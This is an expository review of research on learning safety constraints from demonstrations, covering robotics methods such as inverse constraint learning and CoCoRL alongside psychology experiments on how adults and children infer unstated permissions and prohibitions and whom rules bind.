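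For the agile car, the tube was barely larger than the obstacle. Earlier research mostly used agile robots, which, according to the paper, gave the impression that the learned constraint is simply the failure set. The cup example gives the same impression, because a person can stop at the edge of a rug.

### Using the rule in another car

Suppose the learner has watched only a heavy car whose brakes slow it at 4 m/s². This car needs 50 meters to stop from 20 m/s, so the learner forbids going that fast within 50 meters of the tree. If it applies this rule to a light car that can stop in 25 meters, it rules out a lot of safe driving. Qadri and colleagues conclude that a constraint learned from a less agile system makes a more agile one too cautious.

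They expect excess caution in the other direction too, when a less agile car uses a constraint learned from a moderately agile one. This doesn't seem to follow from their assumptions. They assume that the heavy car's tube contains the light car's. A heavy car that stays out of its own tube also stays out of the smaller one, so the light car's rule doesn't forbid anything the heavy car could safely do. For example, a heavy car that starts braking 50 meters from the tree never enters the light car's margin as it stops.

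In this direction, the heavy car may react too late. A planner with a model of the heavy car's braking can calculate that the car must start braking 50 meters from the tree. But an alarm set to the light car's margin would sound only at 25 meters, and the heavy car would still hit the tree at about 51 km/h.

Qadri and colleagues suggest recovering the failure set by learning a constraint from each of several systems and keeping only the states that all of them forbid. For the two cars, this would leave the light car's margin, since it lies entirely inside the heavy car's. The result can be smaller than the most agile vehicle's margin only if the vehicles have different strengths, for instance if one brakes well and another steers well. They also suggest defining constraints on features that don't depend on how the system moves.

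Zhang and colleagues separate the harm from the margin in another way, by modeling the movement explicitly. An error in the movement model can then cause an error in the inferred boundary, and they also analyze how large that error can be.

*Inverse Safety Filtering* (Nguyen, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses more detailed knowledge of the demonstrator. Robots watch one another's actions, which a safety filter has already adjusted to keep the acting robot safe. The observer uses the filter's structure to infer the constraint behind an action. Nguyen and colleagues prove that the inference converges, give conditions under which it can recover the constraint, and test the method on four-legged robots. The method would be harder to use on human drivers, who differ in how much room they leave and usually can't say how they decide.

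### When the margin is more useful

The margin is useful to someone building a safety filter, because a filter given only the tree's position might not intervene until the car was certain to hit it. In *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning*, Yang and Sibai (2025) therefore treat the result of Qadri and colleagues as an advantage and use the learned constraint to train a filter.

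Their filter relies on a control barrier function, which assigns each state a number that is zero or higher if the system can stay safe from there. The closer the number is to zero, the more slowly the filter lets it fall. If the controller proposes an action that would make the number fall too fast, the filter substitutes the nearest action that wouldn't.

Yang and Sibai start with safe demonstrations, a model of how the system moves, and a controller that pursues the goal but ignores safety. They learn the constraint through a game like that of Kim and colleagues, but instead of training a policy, they use the controller and keep it away from forbidden states. They then label new simulated states as safe or unsafe with the learned constraint and train the filter on these labels. The table compares this filter with one trained on the true labels.

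| Simulated task | Collisions, learned labels | Collisions, true labels | Goal reached, learned labels | Goal reached, true labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point robot | 0% | 0% | 80.6% | 86.2% |
| Inverted pendulum | 0.2% | 0.6% | 99.8% | 99.4% |
| Car at fixed speed | 1.8% | 0.3% | 97.6% | 99.6% |
| Quadrotor drone | 17.1% | 1.5% | 77.2% | 98.0% |

Yang and Sibai describe the two filters as comparable overall, which is fair for the pendulum and the car but not for the drone. Part of the drone's problem came from a shortcut they used to speed up training. Without it, collisions fell to 9.3 percent and the drone reached its goal 87.6 percent of the time, though training took about a quarter longer. An earlier method that also learned from safe demonstrations had collisions in 75 percent of the drone's flights.

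Mistakes in the constraint also carry over to the filter, and these can again include treating a detour made for other reasons as a safety measure. In the point robot's task, the constraint marked areas far from the obstacle as forbidden because the demonstrations were concentrated close to it. Performance also depended heavily on the threshold score for classifying a state as unsafe, and Yang and Sibai chose a different threshold for some tasks.

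### Whether a constraint is just a negative reward

As the two paths to a destination showed, a penalty can stop working when other rewards change. *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023) likewise considers explicit safety constraints essential for transferring a learned reward efficiently to new tasks. In *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards*, Lindner, Chen and colleagues (2024) prove the stronger claim that a single penalty sometimes can't explain two demonstrators who obey the same constraint.

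Their proof uses one state and two actions, which could stand for a village with two wells. Nobody may draw more than half of their water from either well, so everyone has to split their trips evenly. Ana likes the wells equally, while Ben gets one more unit of reward from the east well than from the west. An even split can be Ana's best choice only if any penalty is the same at both wells, because otherwise she would always use the one with the lower penalty. Ben would need the penalty at the east well to be one unit higher, so no shared penalty can make an even split the best choice for both of them.

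Even with one demonstrator, a penalty can fail to enforce the rule. If it makes the wells equally attractive to Ben, an even split is one of his best choices, but so is going to the east well every time, which breaks the rule. Lindner and colleagues show that this can happen with any reward that ordinary reward learning could infer from the demonstration. Without a constraint, there is always a best policy that involves no randomness, but the rule here permits only a random one.

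Both arguments rely on a limit on how often people do something. If a rule instead bans an action outright, a large enough penalty will keep everyone from doing it, provided they have a permitted alternative. The practical difficulty is that demonstrations show only the minimum size of that penalty.

Kim and colleagues reply that the impossibility result doesn't apply to their method, because it scales the learned constraint separately for each task. In the village, the shared function could assign a penalty of one to the east well and zero to the west well. Multiplying that penalty by zero for Ana and by one for Ben makes both indifferent between the wells. This answers the proof but gives up a single fixed penalty. The learner needs a limit to determine the right scale for each person, and that limit is what keeps Ben from always choosing the east well.

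For a single task, the penalty weight can absorb the scale of the cost. A program usually solves a constrained problem by maximizing r − λc, where r is the reward, c is the cost and λ is a weight that it raises whenever the policy exceeds the limit. Inverse constraint learning must also find c, so the program searches for c, λ and the best policy in three nested loops. Hugessen, Wiltzer and Berseth (2024), in *Simplifying Constraint Inference with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that the program can learn the product λc directly instead. They prove that this gives an equivalent problem if every positive multiple of a candidate cost is also a candidate. The problem is then ordinary reward learning, except that part of the reward is already known.

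Hugessen and colleagues compared this simpler approach with the 2020 method for continuous movement on five simulated robots. The basic version violated the constraint less often by most measures and earned at least similar rewards. A version with several changes to stabilize training earned higher rewards. Because results varied a lot between runs and the two approaches used different algorithms to train the policy, they don't claim that reward learning is always better.

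Yue, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Constraint Inference in Safety-Critical Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, agree that learning a penalty takes fewer samples than learning a constraint. If each step counts for 90 percent as much as the one before, their upper bound on the samples needed is roughly a hundred times lower for a penalty, other things being equal. But they also tested both in changed versions of four small grid worlds, raising the reward at the goal from 1 to between 2 and 15 and the chance of a random move from 5 to 10 percent. The learned penalties led to unsafe policies, while the learned constraints kept the agent out of the forbidden squares.

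These results don't refute Hugessen and colleagues. Yue and colleagues tested a penalty of fixed size, whereas Hugessen and colleagues recommend treating the learned function as a constraint again in each new task and finding a new weight for it. A program can therefore learn the function as a penalty, as long as it applies the function as a constraint in the new task. The constraint still needs a suitable limit, and it gives weaker protection if that limit is soft. In that case, according to Yue and colleagues, a change in how the environment works can undermine the learned cost, although a change in rewards is less of a problem than it is for a penalty.

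### Whether matching the demonstrator is enough

Kim and colleagues think that trying to recover the true constraint is a "red herring" on realistic problems. Identifying it would require learning the cost of every action in every state, including many actions that the learner will never have a reason to try. They guarantee that the learner will roughly match the demonstrator's safety and reward on a single task. They extend this guarantee to new tasks, where it holds on average if the learner has trained on enough tasks from the same source.

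Lindner and colleagues also avoid identifying the rule, but they don't need to know anyone's reward. They describe each demonstrator by long-run averages of chosen features and permit any policy whose averages are a mixture of the demonstrators'. If the true costs are linear in those features, every such policy is safe. They prove that no larger set has this guarantee without further assumptions. Kim and colleagues object that this makes the learner replay old behavior and could leave it far from the best policy on a new task. "Replay" seems too strong, since a new policy only has to match a mixture of averages, and Lindner and colleagues report safe transfer to new tasks in a driving simulation. But if the best policy for a new task has averages that no mixture matches, the learner can't use it, even if it is safe.

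Kim and colleagues have the better argument for a robot that keeps the same body and does familiar kinds of tasks. The first proof by Qadri and colleagues supports them, because a driver in the same car loses nothing by avoiding the tube instead of the tree. But the guarantee from Kim and colleagues protects less well against a rare task, since a policy can be safe on average and still do badly there. It also doesn't cover a change of body. The driver of the heavy car was safe, but the owner of a light car can't tell from matching that driver's behavior how much of the 50-meter margin was due to the tree and how much to the brakes.

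## Whether unmentioned actions count as permitted or forbidden

Ten trips along the wall are strong evidence about the rug but weak evidence about the pantry. If the host then asks the learner to fetch flour from the pantry, the learner has to go in or refuse. Watching more trips along the wall won't help it decide, so it needs a default for actions its rules don't cover.

The legal scholar John Mikhail distinguishes natural liberty, a default under which whatever is not forbidden is permitted, from residual prohibition, under which whatever is not permitted is forbidden. *Underdetermination and Obligation Rules* (Stegall, Mikhail and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the difference with a parent's rule about the living room. A child told "You can't play in the living room" who applies natural liberty will feel free to play anywhere else in the house, while a child told "You can play in the living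 room" who applies residual prohibition will play nowhere else.

Deciding at random whether an unmentioned action is permitted can't replace a default. Gaus and Nichols (2017), in *Moral Learning in the Open Society*, bring up Buridan's ass, the donkey that starves because it can't choose between two equally good piles of hay. The donkey could sensibly eat from either pile, since both are better than starving. But someone who wants to obey the rules can't choose this way, because incomplete rules don't show whether an act they don't cover would be obedient.

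Demonstrations could in principle make a default for unmentioned actions unnecessary. Kim and colleagues prove that demonstrations can determine a single constraint completely, apart from its scale, if there are as many demonstrators as there are combinations of a state and an action. The constraint must be what keeps each demonstrator from earning more reward, and no demonstrator may behave like a mixture of the others. A grid of 25 cells with four possible moves would require 100 demonstrators who meet these conditions.

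### What a teacher's list implies

A learner who hears the rules from a teacher can often work out whether unmentioned actions are permitted or forbidden. Nichols and Gaus (2018), in *Unspoken Rules*, base this inference on pedagogical sampling, the assumption that a teacher knows the rules and chooses the most informative things to say. A teacher who also wants to be brief will list either the permitted actions or the forbidden ones, whichever are fewer.

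Suppose a farm has four barns, and the teacher says only that mice may visit the red barn and the yellow barn. The other two are probably closed, because if either were open, at most one barn would be closed, and she could have described the farm more briefly by naming that one. Likewise, if she says only that mice must not visit the red and yellow barns, the other two are probably open, because otherwise she could have named the single open barn.

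Nichols and Gaus predicted that people would infer residual prohibition from permissions and natural liberty from prohibitions, and found this in several experiments. Stegall and colleagues repeated the barn experiment with 80 adults. Participants read that an older mouse teaches the others from a rulebook with only two rules, either both permissions or both prohibitions. They then rated, from 1 to 6, how permissible, obligatory and forbidden it was for a mouse named Marky to visit the green barn. Another 40 adults read two obligations instead, such as "Mice must visit the Red Barn."

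| Rules about the red and yellow barns | Green barn permissible | Green barn forbidden | Green barn obligatory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two permissions | 1.93 | 5.02 | 1.34 |
| Two prohibitions | 5.74 | 1.52 | 2.36 |
| Two obligations | 4.02 | 2.68 | 1.32 |

Neither of the first two lists mentions the green barn, but people drew nearly opposite conclusions from them. The result for permissions is more surprising, because a book that contains only two permissions literally forbids nothing, yet most participants thought the green barn was off limits. They must have assumed that nobody would bother to permit two barns on a farm where all four were open. It probably also mattered that they knew the book had only two rules, whereas real teachers seldom say when their list of rules is complete.

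Some of Gaus and Nichols's participants explained their answers in these terms. One assumed that "if the Green barn was off limits, there would be a rule." Another wrote that the barn was allowed until someone said otherwise. Gaus and Nichols also count this second answer as reasoning about the teacher, though it reads more like a plain statement of natural liberty.

### A lean toward liberty

The evidence for residual prohibition is less consistent than the table suggests. In Gaus and Nichols's first two experiments, with 114 and 49 participants, people who had learned prohibitions reliably inferred natural liberty, but the answers of those who had learned permissions didn't differ reliably from chance. Nichols and Gaus also taught some people one permission and one prohibition. Neither the permissions nor the prohibitions were listed in full, so learners could infer little from which rules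 the teacher chose to state, but they still tended to infer natural liberty.

Ordinary experience might explain this. In everyday life, far more acts are allowed than forbidden, so listing the forbidden ones is a quicker way to describe the rules. Someone who has learned many rules this way could come to expect it of new ones. Nichols (2021), in *Rational rules*, argues that people acquire the principle of liberty through this kind of statistical learning. Mikhail instead treats it as part of an innate moral grammar, as May points out in his review of the book. The experiments show that people adjust their default to the rules they hear, which is evidence against a single fixed default, but people could also be choosing between two innate principles.

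The default also depends on the potential for harm. Nichols and Gaus found that people were less inclined to infer that a new action was permitted when it might do harm. A guest told only not to use the oven or the kettle is unlikely to conclude that he may use the host's chainsaw.

Gaus and Nichols nevertheless think that natural liberty is the better default for a society as a whole. People in open societies keep running into situations that no rule covers, and natural liberty lets them try things without first getting approval. They also discuss an objection, which they find in the philosopher Rainer Forst and others, that starting from a presumption of liberty seems to favor liberty unfairly, because the presumption needs no justification while claims of equality or justice do.

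In practice, a list of rules may also be less complete than it looks. Gaus and Nichols describe a one-day cricket match between Australia and New Zealand in February 1981. With one ball left, New Zealand could tie only by hitting it over the boundary without a bounce. The Australian captain, Greg Chappell, told his brother Trevor to roll the ball along the ground, which made that impossible. Officials held that the rules permitted this, but it caused such an uproar that Australia's prime minister became involved. Chappell had applied natural liberty to the written rules and broken an unwritten one. Someone who had learned cricket by watching it instead of reading the rules might have known the unwritten rule.

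### Four-year-olds and the green barn

*Reasoning Beyond Explicit Rules* (2026), a larger study by the same group, covers 115 adults and 120 children aged four to six. The children's conclusions mostly fitted the same two defaults as the adults', but children who had learned prohibitions were stricter than adults about new actions until age five. For example, a four-year-old who hears that two barns are off limits tends to think that a third one is too.

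The 2023 paper gives more detail, but covers only 103 of a planned 120 children. The experimenters simplified the wording to "okay", "not okay" and "have to", then asked whether it was okay for Marky to go into the green barn and whether he had to.

| What children heard about two barns | Green barn is okay | Marky has to go in |
|---|---|---|
| It's okay to go in | 11 of 34 | 9 of 34 |
| It's not okay to go in | 25 of 35 | 13 of 35 |
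| Mice have to go in | 10 of 33 | 7 of 33 |

The figure of 25 out of 35 combines the ages, but the older children were much more likely than the younger ones to say the green barn was okay. Stegall and colleagues suggest that young children might be restrictive because they tend to enforce strict norms, like the three-year-olds who objected after seeing a single action, and because they tend to confuse what someone mustn't do with what someone can't do.

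A four-year-old might also answer "no" without applying any default. She could take the red and yellow barns as two examples of a broader rule that mice should stay out of barns, or she might be inclined to say "no" when an adult asks about something new. The restrictive answer was "no" whichever rules the children had heard, so it is hard to tell from these results whether they believed in residual prohibition or were generally wary.

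Children and adults seemed to differ most about obligations. Twenty-three of the 33 children who heard that mice have to visit two barns said it wasn't okay to visit a third. Adults in the same position reliably denied that the green barn was forbidden, but their average rating of 4.02 for permissibility was not reliably above the midpoint of 3.5, and their answers varied a great deal. These results only partly support Stegall and colleagues' conclusion that adults in this position infer natural liberty. Stegall and colleagues wonder whether adults in cultures with stricter norms would answer as the children did, but they didn't test this.

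### A program that forbids by default

Some machine learning methods have a default built in. Convex Constraint Learning for Reinforcement Learning (CoCoRL), developed by Lindner and colleagues, certifies a policy as safe only if its average features are a mixture of the demonstrators'. This amounts to a formal version of residual prohibition, though they don't describe it that way. For a new task, CoCoRL searches for the certified policy that earns the most reward.

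Suppose the features are a driver's speed and closeness to the car in front, each on a scale from 0 to 1. One driver is slow but follows closely, with averages of (0.2, 0.6). Another is fast but keeps her distance, with averages of (0.6, 0.2). The point halfway between them is (0.4, 0.4), so the program certifies a policy with those averages, even though nobody has demonstrated such a policy.

The program can do this without being given the rule, as long as the rule limits a weighted sum of the features. For example, the rule might limit twice the speed plus the closeness. The first driver then scores 1.0 and the second 1.4. Both comply, so the limit must be at least 1.4, and the halfway policy scores only 1.2. Whatever the weights are, a mixture scores between the drivers it combines, so it can't exceed a limit that all of them respect.

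The program does not certify (0.3, 0.3), even though a car with those averages is slower than the halfway policy and leaves more room. Speed and closeness add up to 0.8 for both drivers and for every mixture of them, but only to 0.6 here. There could be a rule that they must add up to at least 0.8, perhaps because a slow car that leaves a long gap holds up everyone behind it. Both drivers obey this rule, and might have preferred to drive more slowly and farther back if that were allowed.

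Lindner and colleagues prove that for any policy outside the mixtures of the demonstrators' policies, some combination of goals and constraints would make every demonstrator's behavior optimal and that policy unsafe. Certifying any other policy as safe therefore requires a further assumption. Most people would assume that driving more slowly and leaving more room is never forbidden, but a program can't infer this from the demonstrations alone.

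Another demonstration can replace that assumption. If a third driver is both slow and distant, at (0.2, 0.2), the program will certify (0.3, 0.3), which is a mixture of one half the third driver and one quarter each of the other two.

In the cup example, all ten visitors behave alike, so the program has no different behaviors to mix and certifies only the route along the wall. It excludes both the rug and the pantry because nobody went there, whatever their reason. Scobee and Sastry's greedy method instead permits whatever it hasn't banned, and with a strict enough threshold it leaves the pantry open.

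### Liberty outside the features

CoCoRL restricts only what its features measure. In the example, it would certify a car that honked its horn all the way through town, provided that its speed and closeness averaged (0.4, 0.4). It assumes that no constraint depends on anything else, so it permits whatever the designer left out of the features, as natural liberty would.

Leaving out a combination of features can be just as serious. A driver who is both fast and close has less time to stop than one who is only fast or only close, so suppose the real rule limits speed multiplied by closeness to 0.13. If the two original drivers hold a steady speed and distance, each scores 0.12 and complies. A car that drives steadily at (0.4, 0.4) scores 0.16 and breaks the rule, yet the program certifies it. Adding the product as a third feature solves the problem. Every mixture of the two drivers averages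 0.12 on that feature, so the steady car no longer matches any of them. But the designer has to think of adding it, and Lindner and colleagues list the need for suitable features as one of the method's two main limitations, along with the assumption that every demonstration is safe.

### The price of caution

The certified set grows as more people contribute demonstrations. Lindner and colleagues prove that a learner restricted to this set eventually loses no reward, if each demonstrator does as well as the rules allow and new tasks involve the same range of goals. When constraints and rewards are weighted sums of the features, the set of safe policies has flat sides and finitely many corners, and for any goal at least one corner is among the best choices. Each demonstrator reveals one such corner, and the learner eventually sees all the corners it needs for that range of goals.

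For a set with ten corners, the theorem requires a little over a thousand demonstrations to bring the chance of any loss below 5 percent. A second theorem covers demonstrators who pursue their goals only roughly. With two features, β = 1, and each step counting 90 percent as much as the one before, it requires about 2.6 billion demonstrations. That number would be even larger for demonstrators who made fewer mistakes, which shows that the bound is loose.

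In simulations, CoCoRL needed far fewer demonstrations. Lindner and colleagues first tested it on 10-by-10 grids with limits on how often an agent could enter ten of the cells. Its policies were consistently safe, and their rewards approached those of the best safe policy as the number of demonstrations grew. The researchers also tried three methods that learn a reward or penalty from the demonstrations. None produced safe policies, even when given each demonstrator's true reward.

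Kim and colleagues object that CoCoRL makes the learner replay old behavior and so generalizes poorly. The objection is close to literally true when the grid stays the same. Lindner and colleagues built an idealized imitator that remembers every demonstrated policy and picks the best one for each new task, and on an unchanged grid it did exactly as well as CoCoRL. The two matched because, when the reward is a weighted sum of the features, a mixture of policies can't earn more than the best policy in it.

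Lindner and colleagues took demonstrations from a grid where the agent made a random move 20 percent of the time, then tested both methods with the randomness removed. The imitator became unsafe because the same choices now led to different places. CoCoRL found new actions that produced safe averages, because it holds the learner to the demonstrators' averages instead of their actions.

Lindner and colleagues also tested CoCoRL in a driving simulator, at a four-way intersection. In one test, all the demonstrations were left and right turns, and the car then had to go straight. In another, the other drivers were very defensive during the demonstrations and very aggressive afterward. CoCoRL's policies stayed safe in both tests, and earned high rewards once CoCoRL had about 200 demonstrations. The imitation policies did much worse at going straight and were unsafe among the aggressive drivers.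 The policies from reward learning usually avoided crashes, but they violated speed limits and safe distances when these conflicted with their reward.

CoCoRL stayed safe partly because it had a fallback, however. When the planner couldn't find a policy inside the certified set, the car switched to a controller that stopped before the intersection and stayed there, earning no reward. Lindner and colleagues knew that stopping was safe in their simulator. On a real road, standing still at a green light may break a rule, and residual prohibition would forbid it unless someone had demonstrated it.

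### Demonstrators are not listing permissions

Everything a compliant demonstrator does is allowed, but ten demonstrations differ from a list of ten permissions in an important way. They therefore don't necessarily support the inference adults made about the green barn, that everything else is forbidden. Neither the psychologists nor the engineers compare demonstrations with lists of permissions.

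The participants could learn something from hearing two permissions because the teacher might have stated prohibitions instead. A demonstrator doesn't have that choice, because complying with a rule against an act can't show that the act is forbidden. Compliant demonstrations look like a list of permissions whether almost everything is forbidden or almost nothing is, so their form is not evidence for residual prohibition.

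A demonstrator may also not be teaching. The visitors were fetching a cup, not trying to show an onlooker which routes were open. A cautious designer might still keep a robot out of the pantry, but would have to justify this by the harm the robot could do there. If the pantry contains only flour and jam, natural liberty, which would permit the robot to enter, seems a reasonable default.

The comparison works better when someone records demonstrations to train a robot. The owner could walk each permitted route once, including the pointless one through the pantry, and tell the robot that these are the only routes it may use. The robot could then treat any other route as forbidden, much as the adults treated the green barn. But this depends on the owner remembering every route, and people who forget to mention the plates will probably forget some routes too.

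## Rules applied too widely or too narrowly

Suppose a host doesn't want outdoor shoes on the rug. One guest learns this and refuses to cross the rug even in socks. This guest has overgeneralized, applying the rule to an act it doesn't cover. Another guest takes off his shoes but wheels a bicycle across the rug. He has undergeneralized, failing to apply the rule to an act it presumably covers, since tires carry as much mud as shoes.

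A rule also covers certain people and certain situations, and a learner can get each of these wrong separately.

| | Too wide | Too narrow |
|---|---|---|
| Acts | Refusing to cross the rug in socks | Wheeling a bicycle across it |
| People | Scolding the cleaner, who has permission to wear shoes | Assuming that the rule binds only children |
| Situations | Taking off shoes after the host has put the rug in storage | Ignoring the rule when the host is out |

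A learner can apply the same rule both too widely and too narrowly. A child might believe that the rule applies to everyone, including the cleaner, but only while the host is in the house.

### How a partly random policy closes the pantry

Programs that learn constraints tend to forbid too many actions. The simulated robots, for example, learned limits that were stricter than the true ones. Kim and colleagues attribute this partly to the slight randomness that programmers keep in a policy during training, which leads it into states the demonstrators never visited.

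In the cup example with β = 1, such a policy goes through the pantry on 12 of every 100 trips once the rug is closed, so the program gains by banning the pantry. It also gains, though much less, by banning a broom closet that the policy enters once in a thousand trips. It ends up banning every reachable place that the demonstrators didn't use.

Removing the randomness causes the opposite problem, because the program then won't infer that the pantry is off limits. If it really is, the robot will stay out only until someone gives it an errand whose best route goes through the pantry.

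### Learning from several tasks at once

The remedy that Kim and colleagues propose is to learn one constraint from demonstrations of several tasks. Each task has its own known reward, but the environment and the constraint stay the same. The program works as follows:

1. It discards every candidate constraint that any of the demonstrators would have violated.
2. For each task, it finds the policy that earns the most reward under the current constraint.
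3. It picks a new constraint that penalizes these policies as heavily as possible relative to the demonstrators, adding up the differences over all tasks and all rounds so far.
4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 many times, then keeps the constraint that does best on demonstrations it has set aside.

With a single task, the program could set the limit at the demonstrator's level of violation. A new task has no demonstrator, so the multi-task version sets the limit at zero.

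Now suppose the host asks for flour from the pantry, and a visitor goes in and gets it. Four candidate rules were left after ten trips along the wall, and step 1 now eliminates the two that close the pantry. Even a thousand more trips along the wall would not have eliminated them. The extra steps that people took to avoid the rug then favor the rule that closes only the rug.

This works only because the program assumes that the same rule applies to every errand. If the host allows people into the pantry to get food but not to use it as a shortcut, the program has learned to permit something forbidden. A programmer could avoid this by letting the rule depend on the errand, but then the flour trip would not be evidence about trips for the cup, and a partly random policy would lead the program to infer the ban again. The program has to assume something about which situations share a rule, and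 the demonstrations can't test that assumption until someone does something the program thinks is forbidden in that situation.

Kim and colleagues tested the method on a simulated four-legged robot in a maze. The robot could walk through the walls but received a penalty for each step inside one, and the program had to learn where the walls were. In each of ten tasks, the robot went from a starting point on the left to a different goal on the right. After one round, the learned policies matched the demonstrators' reward and violations across all ten tasks. After more rounds, the program recovered roughly the whole layout without ever training in the real maze.

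A network trained on only one of the tasks learned walls that don't exist and would have blocked more than half of the tasks. Training ten separate networks didn't help either, whether Kim and colleagues averaged the ten constraints or took the strictest one for each cell. If only two demonstrators use a corridor, the other eight networks may learn to ban it, so the average leans toward a ban. Taking the strictest constraint is even worse, because a single network can then close the corridor. The multi-task method avoids this by comparing all the policies with all the demonstrators before it bans anything.

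Kim and colleagues measured the program's success on the same ten maze tasks it had learned from. The experiment therefore shows that pooling tasks removes false walls, but it doesn't show how well the robot would do on a new task.

### How many demonstrators would settle it

With enough different demonstrators, a learner could in principle recover the constraint exactly. Kim and colleagues describe each demonstrator by how often they take each action in each state. A limit on average cost forms a flat boundary in the space of possible frequencies, with the permitted policies on one side. Demonstrators who would earn more reward by exceeding the limit lie on this boundary, so enough different ones determine its position, as two points determine a line.

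Suppose the host worries about wear. Crossing the rug costs 2, going through the pantry costs 1, walking along the wall costs nothing, and a visitor's trips may cost no more than 0.4 on average. Two visitors who would both like to exceed this limit divide their trips differently:

| | Rug | Wall | Pantry | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First visitor | 10% | 70% | 20% | 0.4 |
| Second visitor | 15% | 75% | 10% | 0.4 |

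The learner can't see the last column but assumes that both visitors have reached the same limit. In every hundred trips, the second visitor makes 5 more across the rug and 10 fewer through the pantry than the first. If walking along the wall doesn't count toward the limit, a trip across the rug must count exactly twice as much as a trip through the pantry.

Lemma 3.2 in the paper extends this to whole environments, so it requires a different demonstrator for every state-action pair, each acting at the limit of the constraint. Kim and colleagues call these assumptions quite strong.

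The lemma seems to need two qualifications. First, each demonstrator must also take every available action at least occasionally, which puts them inside the space of possible frequencies and not on its edge. Someone who never steps on the rug is on the edge, so the lemma fits budgets like the one for wear but not outright bans. Second, everyone's frequencies add up to 100 percent, so adding the same amount of wear to every route and to the limit would leave the visitors' behavior unchanged. The learner in the example therefore had to know that the wall route caused no wear. This second qualification is harmless, because such a shift doesn't change which policies are allowed.

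Kim and colleagues calculate how many training tasks their weaker guarantee requires, which covers safety only on average over new tasks. Doubling the number of candidate constraints adds only a fixed number of tasks, but halving the permitted error quadruples the number required.

### Whom a rule binds

Many rules cover only some people. Partington and colleagues give an everyday example: cashiers may take money out of the register, but customers may not. In their experiments with the Hibbles and the Glerks, the adults judged both the group that had no violators in the video and a spiky purple visitor from elsewhere, called a Zorg, who wore the same item of clothing. The table gives the share of adults' answers that applied the rule to each outsider, and the share expected from a Bayesian learner with no bias toward either kind of rule.

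| Violators' group, share of island | Applied to other group | Applied to visitor | Unbiased learner, other group | Initial odds needed for a rule binding everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 28% | 42% | under 1% | 243 to 1 |
| 50% | 39% | 48% | 6% | 10 to 1 |
| 80% | 48% | 53% | 29% | 2 to 1 |

The last column comes from Bayes' rule, if we assume that the share of people who apply the rule to the other group reflects how likely they think the rule is to bind everyone. In the first row, four violators from a group that makes up a fifth of the island favor a narrow rule by 625 (5⁴) to 1. To end up at 28 percent, people would have to start out thinking a rule for everyone was 243 times as likely as a narrow one.

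In *When in Rome, do as Bayesians do*, an earlier paper on the same 480 adults, Partington, Nichols and Kushnir (2020) tried initial odds from 2:1 to 200:1. They described the results for the 50 and 80 percent groups as consistent with a moderate bias, but no single bias fits all three rows. A more likely explanation is that some people assumed a rule applies to everybody whatever the numbers, while others paid attention to who had broken it.

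People were also more willing to apply the rule to the visitor than to the other group on the island. This may be because they had seen members of the other group wear ribbons without anyone objecting, but had no such evidence about the visitor. If so, they treated the lack of an objection as weak evidence of permission.

Children took longer to narrow a rule down. Seven- and eight-year-olds restricted the rule to the violators' group in 33 percent of usable trials when that group was small, and in 18 percent when it was large. For five- and six-year-olds, the figures were 8 and 15 percent, a small difference in the opposite direction. In most of their answers, the younger children applied the rule to everyone, including the Zorg.

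The children's stated rules were more sensitive to group size than their choices were. Among children who gave a clear answer when asked what the rule was, 45 percent named a rule for one group when the violators came from the small group, compared with 31 percent when they came from the large one. Partington and colleagues report that even the younger children who gave clear answers showed this pattern. However, they excluded 22 percent of the children's trials because the child hadn't applied the rule even to another member of the violators' own group.

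These participants all saw labelled violations. Partington and colleagues also discuss studies without violations. Children aged 3 to 12 heard that Hibbles eat red berries and Glerks eat purple ones, and most said that it was not okay for a Glerk to eat a red berry. If the children assumed that there was a rule and that people were following it, they had to tie it to the group, because a rule that everyone must eat red berries would have made every Glerk a violator. Tying the rule to the group straight away therefore need not show the opposite bias, towards narrow rules. The doubtful step was assuming a rule at all, as three-year-olds do after watching a single action.

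The content of a rule also affects how widely children apply it. Partington and colleagues cite evidence that children apply moral rules to everyone but conventional rules only to members of the group.

Real rules can apply differently depending on whom people are dealing with. *The social learning and development of intra- and inter-ethnic sharing norms* is about two villages in the Republic of the Congo, where BaYaka foragers and Bandongo fisher-farmers share food within their own groups and, under different rules, with each other. The researchers expected children to learn the rules for their own group first. They asked 179 people aged five and over to choose between keeping two candies and splitting them with an anonymous person, once when that person was from their own group and once when the person was from the other group.

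The researchers found no support for the expected order. They estimated that children's choices reached the adult pattern at an average age of between 11 and 14 in all four cases, but the uncertainty for each ranged from about 5 or 6 to 18 or older. The game was also poorly suited to detecting an order. The estimated rate of sharing was 42 percent before any learning and 36 to 45 percent among adults, so there was hardly any change whose timing they could measure.

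The interviews with 66 adults are more informative. Among the BaYaka, 24 of 31 said they had learned to share within their group by watching or imitating others, and 22 said the same about sharing with the Bandongo. Among the Bandongo, 22 of 35 said someone had told them how to share within their group, and 15 said the same about sharing with the BaYaka.

The researchers suggest that the difference reflects how complex the rules are. BaYaka share with almost anyone who asks, so almost every meal a child watches is an example of the rule. Among the Bandongo, sharing depends on kinship, status and what people owe each other. A child who sees a Bandongo woman give fish to one neighbor and not to another can't easily tell which of these made the difference. This fits the idea that demonstrations teach broad rules more easily than narrow ones, but the evidence relies on adults' memories of their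 childhood. None of the BaYaka mentioned learning by taking plates of food to other households, though the researchers had seen BaYaka adults send children to do this.

### Other acts and other places

A newcomer to a neighborhood sees only a few of the things its residents do and has to guess the rest. In *Children adjust behavior in novel social environment to reflect local prosocial norms*, Schroeder, Darling and Blake (2025) gave 99 children aged 9 to 11 from the Boston area a slideshow tour of an invented place called Neighborhood X. Half of the children saw residents put litter in the trash, hold doors and clean up after their dogs. The other half saw the same people in the same places drop litter, let doors close on others and leave their dogs' mess behind.

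The children then estimated how many residents would do each of five things, three of which the slideshow had not shown: recycling, helping an elderly neighbor with groceries, and keeping a package meant for another house. Even for these three, children who had seen the unpleasant version expected much worse behavior. They were also less generous toward a child who supposedly lived there. When dividing 13 quarters, they typically gave this child 5, although they had typically given 6 to a child from their own neighborhood. Children who had seen the pleasant version typically gave 6 to the child who supposedly lived there.

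Extending a pattern to unseen acts in this way may well be accurate, since someone who leaves a dog's mess on the sidewalk is perhaps also more likely to keep a stranger's package. But the children were predicting what people do, not inferring what they are allowed to do. When Schroeder and colleagues asked how acceptable the five acts were, the children's answers were no different after the tour. So they had not concluded that littering was fine, even where they thought it was common. Schroeder and colleagues acknowledge that the children may also have given less because they disliked the residents or wanted to punish them.

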